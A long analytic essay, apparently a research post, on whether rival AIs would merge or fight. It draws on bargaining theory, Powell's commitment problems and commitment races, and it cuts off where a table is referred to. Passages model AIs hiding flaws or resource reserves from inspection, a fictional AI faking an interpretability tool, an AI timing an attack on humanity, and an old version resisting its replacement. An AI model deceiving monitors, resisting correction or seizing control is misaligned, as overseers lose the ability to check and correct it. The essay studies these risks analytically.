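Dai thought that enforcement was usually a bigger obstacle to human cooperation than bargaining. For example, academics could agree to reward work on the most important problems, but that agreement would be hard to enforce. An agreement to reward published papers is much easier to enforce, so many researchers concentrate on publishing.

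He illustrated the problem with two countries, A and B, that both know A would win a war between them with probability 0.9 and that fighting would cost each side $1 trillion. With reliable enforcement, they could roll a ten-sided die, let A take over on nine of the numbers, and save the cost of the war. Without enforcement, A takes over if it wins the roll and attacks if it loses, so its chance of conquering B is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B's chance of survival falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent if it agrees to the roll and keeps its word.

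B also cannot simply surrender in return for compensation worth a tenth of what is at stake, because A can take the compensation back once it is in control. A merger agreement has the same weakness if the weaker party must give up its means of resistance before it receives anything.

### Building the successor under joint watch

Slepnev proposed a procedure that he thought would make betrayal unprofitable even if neither AI trusted the other. The two AIs would agree on a design for a joint successor, build it somewhere both could monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut themselves down. He argued that they could design the process so that any deviation would help the other side.

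Suppose A and B each control 50 units of resources and would each get the equivalent of 50 from a completed merger. A war would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources used in the fighting. At the start, the odds are even, so each side expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 from war and prefers to merge.

**Agreeing on a design.** Neither AI has given up any resources yet, but the talks may reveal military secrets. If A learns enough to raise its chance of winning above 62.5 per cent, it expects more than 50 from war and should leave the talks. The AIs must be able to discuss the successor without revealing that much about how they would fight.

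While the successor is being built, A could try to hide a flaw in it that makes it serve A alone. If B misses the flaw, A gets all 100 units. If B finds it, the merger fails, they fight, and A expects 40. A does better by cheating unless B has at least a five in six chance of finding the flaw. An inspection that catches four flaws out of five would not deter A unless A also faced some penalty for being caught.

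Transferring resources to the successor in small steps doesn't by itself remove the incentive to attack. Suppose the successor can't yet defend itself. If A transfers 20 of its 50 units and B then attacks instead of matching the transfer, B fights with 50 units against 30 and expects to end up with 50, the same as it would get from the merger. Any larger transfer would make an attack worthwhile. The same calculation applies at every later stage, so whoever goes first can safely transfer at most 40 per cent of what it has left. Its holdings can fall from 50 units to 30, then 18, then 10.8, but never safely to zero. Near the end, an AI with few units left could seize an undefended successor that holds almost all the resources.

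Now suppose the successor can immediately use whatever it receives and will side with the victim of any attack. B then faces A's 50 units no matter how many A has transferred, so betrayal is worth only 40. As B transfers its own resources, its chance of winning falls further. This seems to be the kind of arrangement Slepnev had in mind. It makes the transfer safe only if the successor is loyal to the agreement, so the AIs must be sure of its loyalty before it has enough resources to overpower them.

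**Shutting down the originals.** A commenter objected that one AI, A, could betray the other by staying on when both were supposed to shut down. A powerful successor would make this difficult, but A might still hide a small reserve of resources. If A hides 2 units, it gains 1, because the successor would have used half of them for A's goal anyway. If the agreement requires the successor to confiscate any reserve it finds and reduce A's share by 10 units, hiding the reserve benefits A on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 9 per cent. An AI that doubts the successor's loyalty would also have reason to hide a reserve as insurance.

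The same commenter had found that almost every business deal involved some cheating, and that the cheating took a new form each time. The conditions above cover only the betrayals that someone has thought of. Slepnev replied that a superintelligence could devise a much more secure process than people can. That may be true, but each AI would also use its intelligence to look for weaknesses in the process.

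### Revealing a secret safely

Private information can prevent the procedure from starting. In the earlier example of a hidden weapon, A put its chance of winning at 0.8, while B, which had the weapon, put its own at 0.5. With the resources described above, A would expect 64 units from war and B would expect 40, so no division of the 100 units would satisfy both.

If B reveals the weapon and A can't counter it, A also expects 40 from war, and they can agree. But if A can build a defence after learning about the weapon, A's chance of winning returns to 0.8 and B expects only 16 from war, so B would rather keep the secret and fight.

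Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton studied this problem in 2022 and proposed programs that reveal information conditionally. B's program would read A's and reveal the weapon only if A's program would use the information to set fair terms and not to prepare a defence. They proved that, under certain conditions, agents with such programs can reach efficient outcomes in equilibrium without a third party to mediate, even though the agents started with secrets.

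This would be a large improvement on asking B to tell the truth, but it requires a lot of the AIs. B must be able to prove that the weapon exists and works. A must be able to show that its whole system, including any copies elsewhere, will honour the restriction on using what it learns. It is also harder for B to prove that it has no other weapons than to prove that it has this one, which matters if the terms depend on B's total strength.

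The two AIs may still read the same evidence differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the usual theory of bargaining with private information requires each side to know the other's prior beliefs about what might be hidden. If B thinks its threat is credible but A's prior makes a bluff seem much more likely, they may fight even though both are reasoning carefully.

If A must show B its source code to prove that it will keep its promise, B also learns A's other plans. One critic of Slepnev's proposal argued that both sides would need a neutral arbiter with all their information and control over all the relevant resources, so they would have to build something like a merged superintelligence before bargaining. The conditional programs are meant to avoid this, but they can do so only if each AI can check the promised restriction without reading everything else.

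### When one side can't check the other's work

The inspections are hardest when one AI is much more capable than the other. Gatlen, replying to AI 2027, compared this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay the full price of a good one. He thought the weaker AI would need better terms to make up for the risk that the stronger one was deceiving it, possibly better than the stronger one would accept.

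Suppose the weaker AI has a 10 per cent chance of getting everything by fighting. The stronger AI offers it a 20 per cent share in a joint successor. If the weaker AI thinks the successor has an even chance of being honest, the offer is worth 10 per cent, no more than fighting. The stronger AI could offer 30 per cent, but it loses nothing by promising more if the successor is rigged. A larger offer also gives the stronger AI more reason to cheat, since an honest successor would leave it with less.

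A weak checker can sometimes verify a stronger author's work. Duclaux and colleagues had AI agents write most of a formal proof about 159,000 lines long, then used a separate program to check every theorem. They didn't need to trust the agents, because a false proof would fail the check. A stronger AI might likewise give a weaker one a proof that their successor will pursue the agreed utility function. But they would first have to define exactly what it means for the successor to pursue that function, which may be very difficult if its goals are spread through a neural network. A proof about the successor's program would also not show that its hardware runs only that program.

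The lottery Gatlen suggested as an alternative to a successor would delete one of the AIs at random. In his example, fighting gives the stronger AI a 40 per cent chance of taking control and the weaker one a 10 per cent chance, with a 50 per cent chance that both are destroyed. A lottery with 80 and 20 per cent odds would double each AI's chance and keep the ratio at four to one.

He recognised that it would be hard to make sure the loser is deleted, since it would do better to fight. If the odds in a fight stay the same after the draw and the loser always fights, the overall odds are 40, 10 and 50 again, so the lottery achieves nothing.

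If only the stronger AI breaks the agreement, it takes control with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The weaker AI's chance is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, down from 0.1 without the agreement. This is the same problem as in Dai's die roll, with the added danger that both sides are destroyed. The AIs could ask a third AI to carry out the deletion, but they would have to trust it with enough power to destroy either of them, which raises many of the same problems as building a joint successor.

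### Two fictional agreements

The two scenarios from the AI Futures Project illustrate how these mechanisms might work in practice. They are fiction, so they are not evidence that the mechanisms would work or that AIs would choose them.

In the story *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the American and Chinese AIs have helped both countries build huge arsenals by 2029. The AIs then design a joint successor and its hardware, under the slogan "trust, but verify". International monitors watch as the United States and China each replace all the chips running their old AIs. This follows Slepnev's procedure fairly closely. The new hardware matters because inspecting the successor's code would be of little use if either side could tamper with the chips that run it.

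The weaker AI's trust is harder to explain. In the story, the Chinese AI is mildly superhuman in early 2028, and the American one is wildly superintelligent by the middle of that year. The American AI has already built a fake tool for inspecting its own thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that those thoughts are harmless. The Chinese AI understands what its rival is doing and would have good reason to worry about a similar trick in the successor. The Chinese AI's arsenal gives its rival a reason to offer a deal, but doesn't help it check whether the deal is honest.

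The 2026 scenario enforces cooperation differently at each stage. When the American AI Agent-4 and the Chinese AI Deep-1 form their "corporate merger", each would like to cooperate only until it can betray the other and seize power alone. Neither gets the chance, because both remain too weak to win alone. Their dependence on each other enforces the agreement without verification, but only while that weakness lasts.

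By December 2027 they also need a deal with Elara-3, the AI that works for the United States. Dependence can't enforce this deal, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to defeat them both, and they have a smaller chance of developing weapons that would defeat it. The parties start with crude measures that people can check by physical inspection. They shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger system. Intelligence agencies search for hidden computers, and the United States watches for new biological weapons.

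These measures do enormous economic damage, so they are only temporary. The AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty, along with chips that can run nothing else, but making enough of these chips takes nearly a year. Until then, any party that finds a way around the inspections could break the deal. AI Futures Project notes that the treaty could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that it holds in the scenario largely because that outcome was easier to model.

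Agent-4 and Deep-2 (formerly Deep-1) are still not entirely sure that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1's goals, even when it is running on most of the world's AI chips. By then they can do little more, so they wait to see whether it gives them their share of space.

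## Does the case for merger survive when one side is gaining on the other?

A merger fixes each AI's weight when they agree to it, but their relative strength may keep changing. If the paperclip AI is ahead today but the thumbtack AI is growing faster, weights that match today's odds will soon seem to favor the paperclip AI too much. The thumbtack AI has a reason to put off the deal, or to sign it and break it later. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack while it is still ahead.

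Forum writers have raised this objection several times. One suggested that an AI maximising red paperclips and an AI maximising blue ones would settle on a mix that reflected their relative power. Another replied that "each AI will always weigh/consider/scheme at getting the other's proportion of control". In a different exchange, a sceptic asked how anyone could know that a party would not renege on a fair division of the future "after some previous version of them has agreed" to it. The reply was that an AI able to modify itself can decide once "who to be, how to live, from now on", because changing itself changes all its later decisions.

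That answer works only if both AIs decide before the balance of power shifts and neither can reverse the decision. Political scientists have studied what happens when parties cannot bind themselves this way.

### Why the side that is ahead attacks

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gives a general condition under which two parties fight even though neither has any secrets. In his model, the parties share a stream of benefits that arrives each period. Either can use force at any time to seize its expected share of all the benefits still to come, but force destroys some of their value. The parties can divide the current period's benefits but cannot commit to any division of later ones.

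Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute resources that yield 1 unit of value per period. Both value a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole stream, and each side loses 1 unit by fighting. Both know that A would win with probability 0.6 if the war started now, but only 0.2 if it started in any later period.

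If A attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. To keep the peace, B can let A have all of this period's output, worth 1. But from next period B could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from a war, so it will then accept no less than 7 of the stream's 10, leaving at most 3 for A. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to A, which is less than 5, so A attacks.

B would promise A more, because the attack would leave B with only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. But A knows that once B is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise.

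The result depends on how far A's chance of winning falls:

| A's chance from next period | What B could then get by fighting | The most A can get from peace | What A gets by attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no change) | 3 | 7.3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.34 | 5.6 | about 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 3.7 | 5 |

A attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.34. Powell's general condition compares the shift in power with the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what it could get by fighting now. Here the surplus is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. If A's chance falls to 0.2, the amount B can secure rises from 3 to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. This increase of 3.3 exceeds the surplus, so no peaceful path can satisfy both sides. If A's chance falls only to 0.4, the increase is 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5, and peace is possible.

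Peace also depends on who sets the terms after the shift. The table assumes that A can give B only the least it would accept. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, considers a version in which the rising side makes all the offers. If B made all the offers here, it would leave A only what A could get by fighting later. A would then attack unless its chance of winning stayed above about 0.54, so even a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 would start a war.

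### Agreeing on the facts is not enough

Slepnev and Alexander both expected AIs to avoid a war if they agreed on how it would go, but in Powell's model, A and B fight even though they agree on every fact.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thought that some real wars looked more like commitment problems than failures of information. A quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and after the first few years both sides usually have a good understanding of each other's strength and tactics. In the 1930s, British leaders were at first deeply unsure of Hitler's aims, and they moved towards war as they became more confident that he wanted things they would not give him. Two AIs that opened their records to each other could likewise move towards conflict as they learned more about each other. Powell described his emphasis on commitment over information as a hunch based on limited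 evidence.

Powell traced the first-strike problem to the same mechanism. An AI that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the advantage of striking first, which can shift power enough to rule out peace even if neither AI is growing faster.

A concession can also raise the other side's odds of winning if it hands over a source of power, like the islands that Finland refused to give Stalin. Fearon's original model implied that any sudden jump in the odds, however small, could lead very patient parties to war. Powell found that this depended on treating the losses from war as negligible compared with the value of the whole future. If war destroys a fraction *d* of that value, the jump must be at least *d* / (1 − *d*) to lead to war. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, for example, giving B a chip factory could lead to war only if it raised B's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage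 points.

Power can also shift inside one of the parties. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in office. Suppose the current version of an AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Suppose also that it cares only about what happens under its own control, and that it expects to keep control after a victory but sees an even chance that its developers will replace it in peacetime. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the prize to it, while a peaceful offer of the entire prize is worth only 0.5, so no offer from a rival could persuade it not to fight.

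### Would a slower shift help?

Powell doubted that differences in economic growth shift military power between states quickly enough to cause wars in this way, although he admitted that such simple models are hard to match to real numbers. A state that sees its position weakening can also slow the decline by shifting spending to weapons. An AI's strength might change much faster than a state's, depending on how quickly a lead in AI development grows.

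A slow shift isn't always safe, though. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in equal steps over *k* periods, and A receives all the output until the fall is complete. B will insist on at least 7 from that point on, so the most A can get from peace is 10 − 7 × 0.9ᵏ. This is 4.33 for a two-period fall, 4.90 for three periods and 5.41 for four. A therefore attacks at once unless the fall takes at least four periods, even though neither step in a two-period fall would be large enough to rule out peace by itself.

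The problem is worse if the AIs are patient. If both valued the next period at 0.99 of the present one, and the stream were still worth 10 in total, the fall would have to take 34 periods. An AI that plans to expand across galaxies cares mostly about what happens after the shift, so a few good years beforehand would do little to reassure it.

Uncertainty about whether the shift will happen makes peace more likely. Suppose A's chance will fall to 0.2 with probability *s* and otherwise stay at 0.6. The best peace is then worth 7.3 − 3.6*s* to A, so A attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 64 per cent likely.

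The models firmly predict that the rising side will wait. But in *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they entered the Second World War. A weaker AI that is catching up may therefore be less patient than the models predict, perhaps because it fears that its rival will stop it from growing.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) make a different criticism, that the standard account is incomplete because it does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. A and B's war solves it by eliminating one of them, but a real war might leave both AIs alive, though damaged, and no better able to trust each other.

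### What a binding merger changes

Suppose A and B can merge immediately and irreversibly, with a total of 10 to divide. A gets 5 by attacking, so it wants a merger that gives it at least 5. B gets 3 if A attacks, so it will concede up to 7. Any merger that gives A between 5 and 7 is better than war for both. Nash's bargaining rule would give 6 to A and 4 to B.

These terms will look unfair to B if it considers how strong it would have been next period. But A would have attacked first, so B would not have reached next period unharmed. B's prospect of growing stronger rules out an ordinary treaty but not this merger, because after merging B no longer exists as a separate party that could demand better terms.

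A's weight of 0.6 depends on A being able and willing to use its lead to attack, not just on being ahead today. If A could not attack, B could wait one period and then secure 7, which is worth 6.3 now. B would therefore refuse any merger that gave it less than 6.3, leaving A with at most 3.7.

Making war more destructive can remove that threat. If A lost 2.5 by fighting instead of 1, attacking would be worth only 3.5, so A would prefer the peace worth 3.7. B could then safely turn down the merger that gives A 6. The prospect of a very destructive war therefore protects the rising AI and makes it less willing to merge on today's terms.

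If A's chance of winning a war will fall only to 0.4, the two can reach a peace worth up to 5.5 to A without merging. A merger might still save the resources they would use to trade and guard their borders, but they don't need one to avoid a preventive war.

### Finishing before the shift

If the merger takes a whole period to complete, B will be able to get 7 by fighting by the time it is done, so B will either leave the talks or demand new terms. A would again get at most 3.7, so it would do better to attack on the first day.

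Suppose the AIs agree to give A 6, but they might not finish merging before the shift. If A gets 6 when they finish in time and 3.7 when they don't, it should agree only if it thinks they have at least a 57 per cent chance of finishing in time. B has some control over that chance. It gets 4 if the merger is on time and at least 6.3 if it is late, so it can gain by drawing out any dispute over the successor's design. A forum commenter listed this among the ways a merger could fail, saying that the weaker side prolongs the talks if it is gaining power.

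A could set a deadline and attack if B misses it. But joint construction and verification may take time even when both sides are honest, and A might not be able to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary technical problem. Setting the deadline too early may start a war over an honest delay, while setting it too late means A loses the ability to enforce it.

The irreversible merger therefore answers the objection only if the AIs can complete it before the shift and the declining AI can credibly threaten to fight if they don't merge.

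### Could the rising side reassure its rival without merging?

To avoid the attack, B might offer to give up some of its future strength. States sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't do it more often. If B held back its growth so that A's chance fell only to 0.35, A could get slightly more than 5 from peace and would not attack. B would get nearly 5, much better than the 3 it expects from war. A merger is an extreme version of this concession, in which B gives up all its independent growth.

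B could also give A more at the start if a third AI lent it the difference. A needs 5 and can get only 3.7, because B has only one period's output to hand over. Another 1.3 from the third AI would make peace as good as war for A. Powell notes that loans or foreign aid can have this effect between states. The third AI would need some way to make B repay, and A would have to use the transfer immediately or keep it somewhere B could not seize later.

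Another option is a deposit that B loses if it breaks the agreement. Suppose A takes all of this period's output and B promises A 4.44 of the 10 that remain next period, which makes peace worth 5 to A. B keeps 5.56 but could get 7 by fighting. A deposit worth more than 1.44 to B would remove its incentive to fight, as long as B could not recover the deposit by winning the war.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could use such deposits and other commitments to convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think deposits are among the more promising options, but doubt that anyone could make them large enough, because a sum that matters today could seem trivial to a country whose economy and power had grown enormously.

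They are more doubtful about spending money solely to show good intentions. A state that planned to betray its rivals would pay as readily as an honest one, because it would gain even more than the honest one would from avoiding an attack while it grew. For the same reason, A should not trust B just because B has made an expensive gesture.

Patell and Guest also worry that a state's aims may change as it becomes more powerful, which gives some force to the forum sceptic's question about previous versions. Even if today's B sincerely intends to honour a treaty, a later version with different goals may not. The most ambitious remedy they discuss is to build AI systems that cannot, or will not, help with an attack. For this to last, each system would also have to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the restriction. They point out that developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests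 reliably, and that rivals would also have to check for other, secret systems. A merger needs a similar guarantee for the joint successor and everything it later builds.

### Paying for weapons that nobody builds

An AI can also build up its strength to improve its bargaining position. Slepnev had suggested that if a war with a paperclip AI would destroy some amount of resources, it would be better to merge and use half that amount to make paperclips. A commenter objected that this gives the paperclip AI a reason to increase the resources needed to defeat it, so it will build weapons and start an arms race. Slepnev replied that the AI need not build anything, because both sides would predict the resources lost in an arms race or war and take this into account in their bargain.

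Suppose A and B are equally strong and would each get 5 from a merger. Either can spend 0.5 on weapons that raise its share by 1 at the other's expense. If only A arms, A ends up with 5.5 and B with 4. If both arm, their shares stay the same and each ends up with 4.5. As in the earlier arming game, both therefore arm. But if they can foresee this and merge before arming, each gets 5.

The same reasoning applies if only A can build the weapons. Building them would give A 5.5 and leave B with 4, so the two might agree that A won't build them and that A gets 5.75 and B 4.25. B would then be conceding something to A because A could build the weapons, even though it hasn't.

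Slepnev's reply therefore has a sound basis, but it requires the AIs to meet before they arm, agree on what each could build, and merge before either can build it. A finished weapon is also easier to demonstrate than the ability to make one, so an AI whose claims nobody believes may decide to build the weapon. Armies and laboratories could also arm their AIs long before the AIs can negotiate with each other.

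If they never merge, the expense of staying armed can lead to war. Suppose two equally strong AIs each receive half of the output, worth 5 in total to each. A war would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each, and the winner could stop spending on defence. If each AI must spend more than 0.1 per period to deter an attack, peace is worth less than 4 and both would rather fight. Powell illustrates this with a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the indefinite expense of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment. This favours merging, because a merger would end the expense without a war.

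### Commitment races

An AI may also try to improve its position by committing before its rival does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that care only about the consequences of their choices, and not about whether someone's past misbehaviour created their current options. If A has already committed to fight unless it gets a large share, and B is an agent of this kind, B will give in whenever that is better for B than fighting. A therefore gains by committing first, as B would have if it had done so.

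In the example, A could commit to accepting no less than 6.9. B would get 3.1, slightly more than the 3 it expects from war, so it should agree. B could instead commit to accepting no less than 4.9, leaving A with 5.1, and A should agree. But if each makes its commitment before learning of the other's, their demands add up to 11.8, more than the 10 available, and they go to war even though both would have preferred any of a range of mergers.

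The race pushes both AIs to commit early, when they know least about each other. This is especially dangerous if their relative strength is changing. B might commit to rejecting any deal based on today's odds, without yet realising how easily A could attack. A might commit to attacking if there is any delay, without yet knowing how long an honest merger takes. *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post by Kokotajlo, opens with a warning that its claims are strong, vague and weakly held. By September 2020 he had added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

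Kokotajlo hoped that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to avoid this trap, but he thought an AI might already be in a race by the time it could redesign its own reasoning. Human developers could also build bad commitments into early systems. Yudkowsky is more optimistic that very capable AIs would find a good solution, while another forum writer doubts that one exists even in theory.

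In April 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligence could protect itself by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The more modest claim that remained was that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method might prevent a disaster. In the example, the demands exceed the total by 1.8. A method would save the merger if it made both AIs give up part of that excess and kept them from demanding more in anticipation.

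### What states might do

Recent research on preventive attacks in a race to advanced AI concerns states, mainly the United States and China. It is relevant because states might still control the AIs, or the weapons, when one side pulls ahead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance on a broad range of tasks. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A leader that attacks to preserve its monopoly is in much the same position as A.

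*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on how dangerous the race would be. In it, Fearon, whose theory of war Powell built on, argues that AGI would not allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from networks, and the attacker could never fully test its plan. If he is right, a declining nuclear power usually could not threaten an attack it would gain from. That would make preventive war less likely, but it would also remove the threat that persuades B to merge on today's terms.

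Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A state might attack because it fears a disarming first strike that is technically impossible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also distinguishes what China believes about American superintelligence from what the technology could do. It notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's approach will lead to superintelligence. A state that doubts the shift is coming has less reason to attack or to make concessions.

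Some proposals aim to make waiting safer rather than to secure a binding deal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a plan in which great powers would threaten to attack each other's AI projects, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the model, resilience would limit how far a lagging state's chances fell.

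*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the choice between racing and cooperating as a trust dilemma with two equilibria: both sides cooperate, or both race. Conditional commitments could in principle secure cooperation, but the paper argues that no realistic commitment between states is strong enough when their survival is at stake. Supporters of merger think AIs could make such a commitment by replacing themselves with a merged system. But if governments still control the data centres and the weapons, the AIs cannot complete a merger without government help, and a government that sees its lead disappearing may attack before its AI has finished negotiating.

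## When would one system simply win, and could the others stop it?

An AI that is sure to beat its rivals without heavy losses has little reason to merge with them. The bargains in the previous sections depended on each side having some chance of winning a war, or at least being able to inflict heavy losses. On the domination view, one system will get so far ahead that its rivals can neither win nor inflict such losses.

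### The case for a single winner

A forum writer argued in 2022 that AIs with unlimited goals would be as dangerous to each other as to humanity. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser would each try to use all the matter there is, so each must eventually destroy the other. A software update can also create this kind of conflict. If an AI's goal is to make blue paperclips and its developers design the next version to make red ones, the old version has a reason to stop its replacement.

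The writer used a simple model to work out when such an AI would attack. Its chance of overcoming humanity starts at 1 per cent and grows over time, but the number of rival AIs grows too, and each AI is equally likely to win the final fight among them. The AI's overall chance of winning is therefore its chance against humanity divided by the number of AIs. Suppose its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of AIs, starting from one, grows by half. Its overall chance rises from 1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent after about six and a half years, when it becomes certain to beat humanity. It should attack then, because waiting longer would only add rivals.

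If the two growth rates are swapped, the AI's overall chance of success is never better than on the first day, so it should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail. The writer found this fairly reassuring because a series of failed attacks would warn people of the danger.

The model assumes that only one goal can win, which a merger would change. It also treats the AIs as equals, and the argument that one would dominate is stronger when they are unequal. Bostrom calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is big enough for one project to take over the world. *The polarity problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, quotes his example. In it, an AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and the leading project starts six months before the next one. Progress is slow for the first nine months,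 until the AI reaches a crossover point where it mostly drives its own improvement, and the rest takes only three months. The leader is therefore strongly superintelligent by month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

AIs that obey their owners might not avoid this contest. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a world with many obedient AIs that can improve themselves. It argues that their owners would face a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which an owner who secretly builds up intelligence and weapons and then attacks first would probably win. It also predicts that the first project to build such an AI would have trouble stopping others from doing the same. One reader saw a tension between these claims, because if striking first usually works, the first project should be able to stop the others. Both claims could be true if attacking gets easier as AI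 improves, but then the result also depends on how quickly defences improve.

### Attack time, defence time and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model has a leader that always attacks and a follower that always tries to defend itself. Three lengths of time decide the result:

- the attack time, AT, which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack
- the defence time, DT, which the follower needs to protect itself
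- the lag time, LT, by which the follower started later

The leader wins if the time it needs to attack (AT) is less than its lead time (LT) plus the time the follower needs to build a defence (DT), or AT < LT + DT. For example, if an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10, and the follower is 15 days behind, the follower's defence is ready on day 25 and both AIs survive. If the follower were 25 days behind, its defence would not be ready until day 35, and the leader would strike first, on day 30.

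The time each AI takes to develop drops out of the formula because it delays both equally. Bostrom thought that a takeoff that began slowly and then sped up would widen the gap between projects. The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that a finished defence works against any attacker. In Bostrom's example, an AI not much above human level would have to hold off a superintelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether a better model would include the two sides' relative capabilities.

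The probability of a single winner can be estimated from beliefs about the length of the lag and how long attacks and defences take. Someone confident that the lag will last months, while attacks and defences take days, might put that probability at 92 per cent or more. If the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence about 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence 3, the probability is about 0.3 per cent. In these illustrative examples, the result depends heavily on whether an attack takes longer than the lag.

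There is some reason to expect quick attacks, at least on computers, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1 per cent chance of fixing the flaw the attacker found. But a defender that invests enough to find and repair nearly all the flaws leaves the attacker very few to exploit.

In a more realistic version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to gain. Suppose it values victory at 1, not attacking at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.4. It will attack if its chance of success exceeds about 17 per cent. If retaliation makes failure worth 0, it needs a chance above 50 per cent. The threat of strong retaliation can therefore protect a follower whose defences are unreliable.

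An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has less reason to attack. A follower's attack succeeds only if the attack time plus the lag is less than the defence time (AT + LT < DT). Suppose an attack takes two months, a defence takes one, and the lag is six. The leader's attack would succeed and the follower's would fail, so an AI that thinks it is equally likely to be either has only an even chance of success. Its rival may also have attacked while the AI had no defence.

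More rivals make domination harder, because the winner has to beat them all. If the fights are independent, an AI with a 92 per cent chance of beating each rival has a 78 per cent chance of beating all three of three rivals, and a 43 per cent chance of beating all ten of ten. Having to divide its forces would lower those chances further.

All these versions leave out bargaining, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect private information and commitment problems to prevent it. The models therefore assume that AIs can't make binding mergers, so they don't help to decide whether AIs could.

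### From a lead in time to a lead in strength

The same lead could be a minor advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every *T* months, a system *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its rival. A one-month lead makes it 1.19 times as capable if doubling takes four months, but 16 times as capable if doubling takes a week (counting four weeks to a month).

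If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's stays the same. If improvement gets harder and each doubling takes longer, that ratio shrinks. Suppose a system's capability equals the square of the number of months it has spent improving. A leader that started one month before its rival is four times as capable after its second month, but only 1.23 times as capable after its tenth.

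If improvement gets easier, a small lead can quickly become enormous. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes four months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After seven months, the leader is twice as capable as a rival one month behind. Less than a month later, it is nearly 17 times as capable. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but perhaps not before the leader had taken control.

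The time needed to train models and build hardware could slow a leading system's progress. If each new model takes three to six months to train, a leader that is a few months ahead gets only one or two rounds of improvement before its rival starts doing the same. More chips and power stations would take even longer to build. An AI that could improve itself without retraining would avoid some of these delays.

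The leader also has to turn its capability into control before the others catch up. Sabotaging rivals' computers might take days or weeks, whereas winning political influence or buying most of the world's chips would probably take years. Good computer security at the other laboratories might therefore do more to prevent domination than doing slightly faster research. That security would also protect a dangerous AI from a well-intentioned leader that wanted to stop it.

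The leader might try to lengthen its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Forum writers disagree about whether this would work. A project that refuses to sell its technology earns less than rivals that trade, so it should eventually be able to afford fewer chips and less outside technology. But rich investors or a government might fund it for several years, which could be long enough for the secrecy to work.

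### How much does superior strength matter?

Being twice as strong as a rival might give a system a modest advantage in a fight or make victory nearly certain. The economist Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied contests in which parties can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. If the two sides' forces are F₁ and F₂, the first side's chance of winning is

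F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive superior force is. A side with twice the force wins 67 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 94 per cent of the time when *m* is 4.

If force is proportional to capability, the formula and the doubling times above give the leader's chance of winning with a one-month lead, shown in the table.

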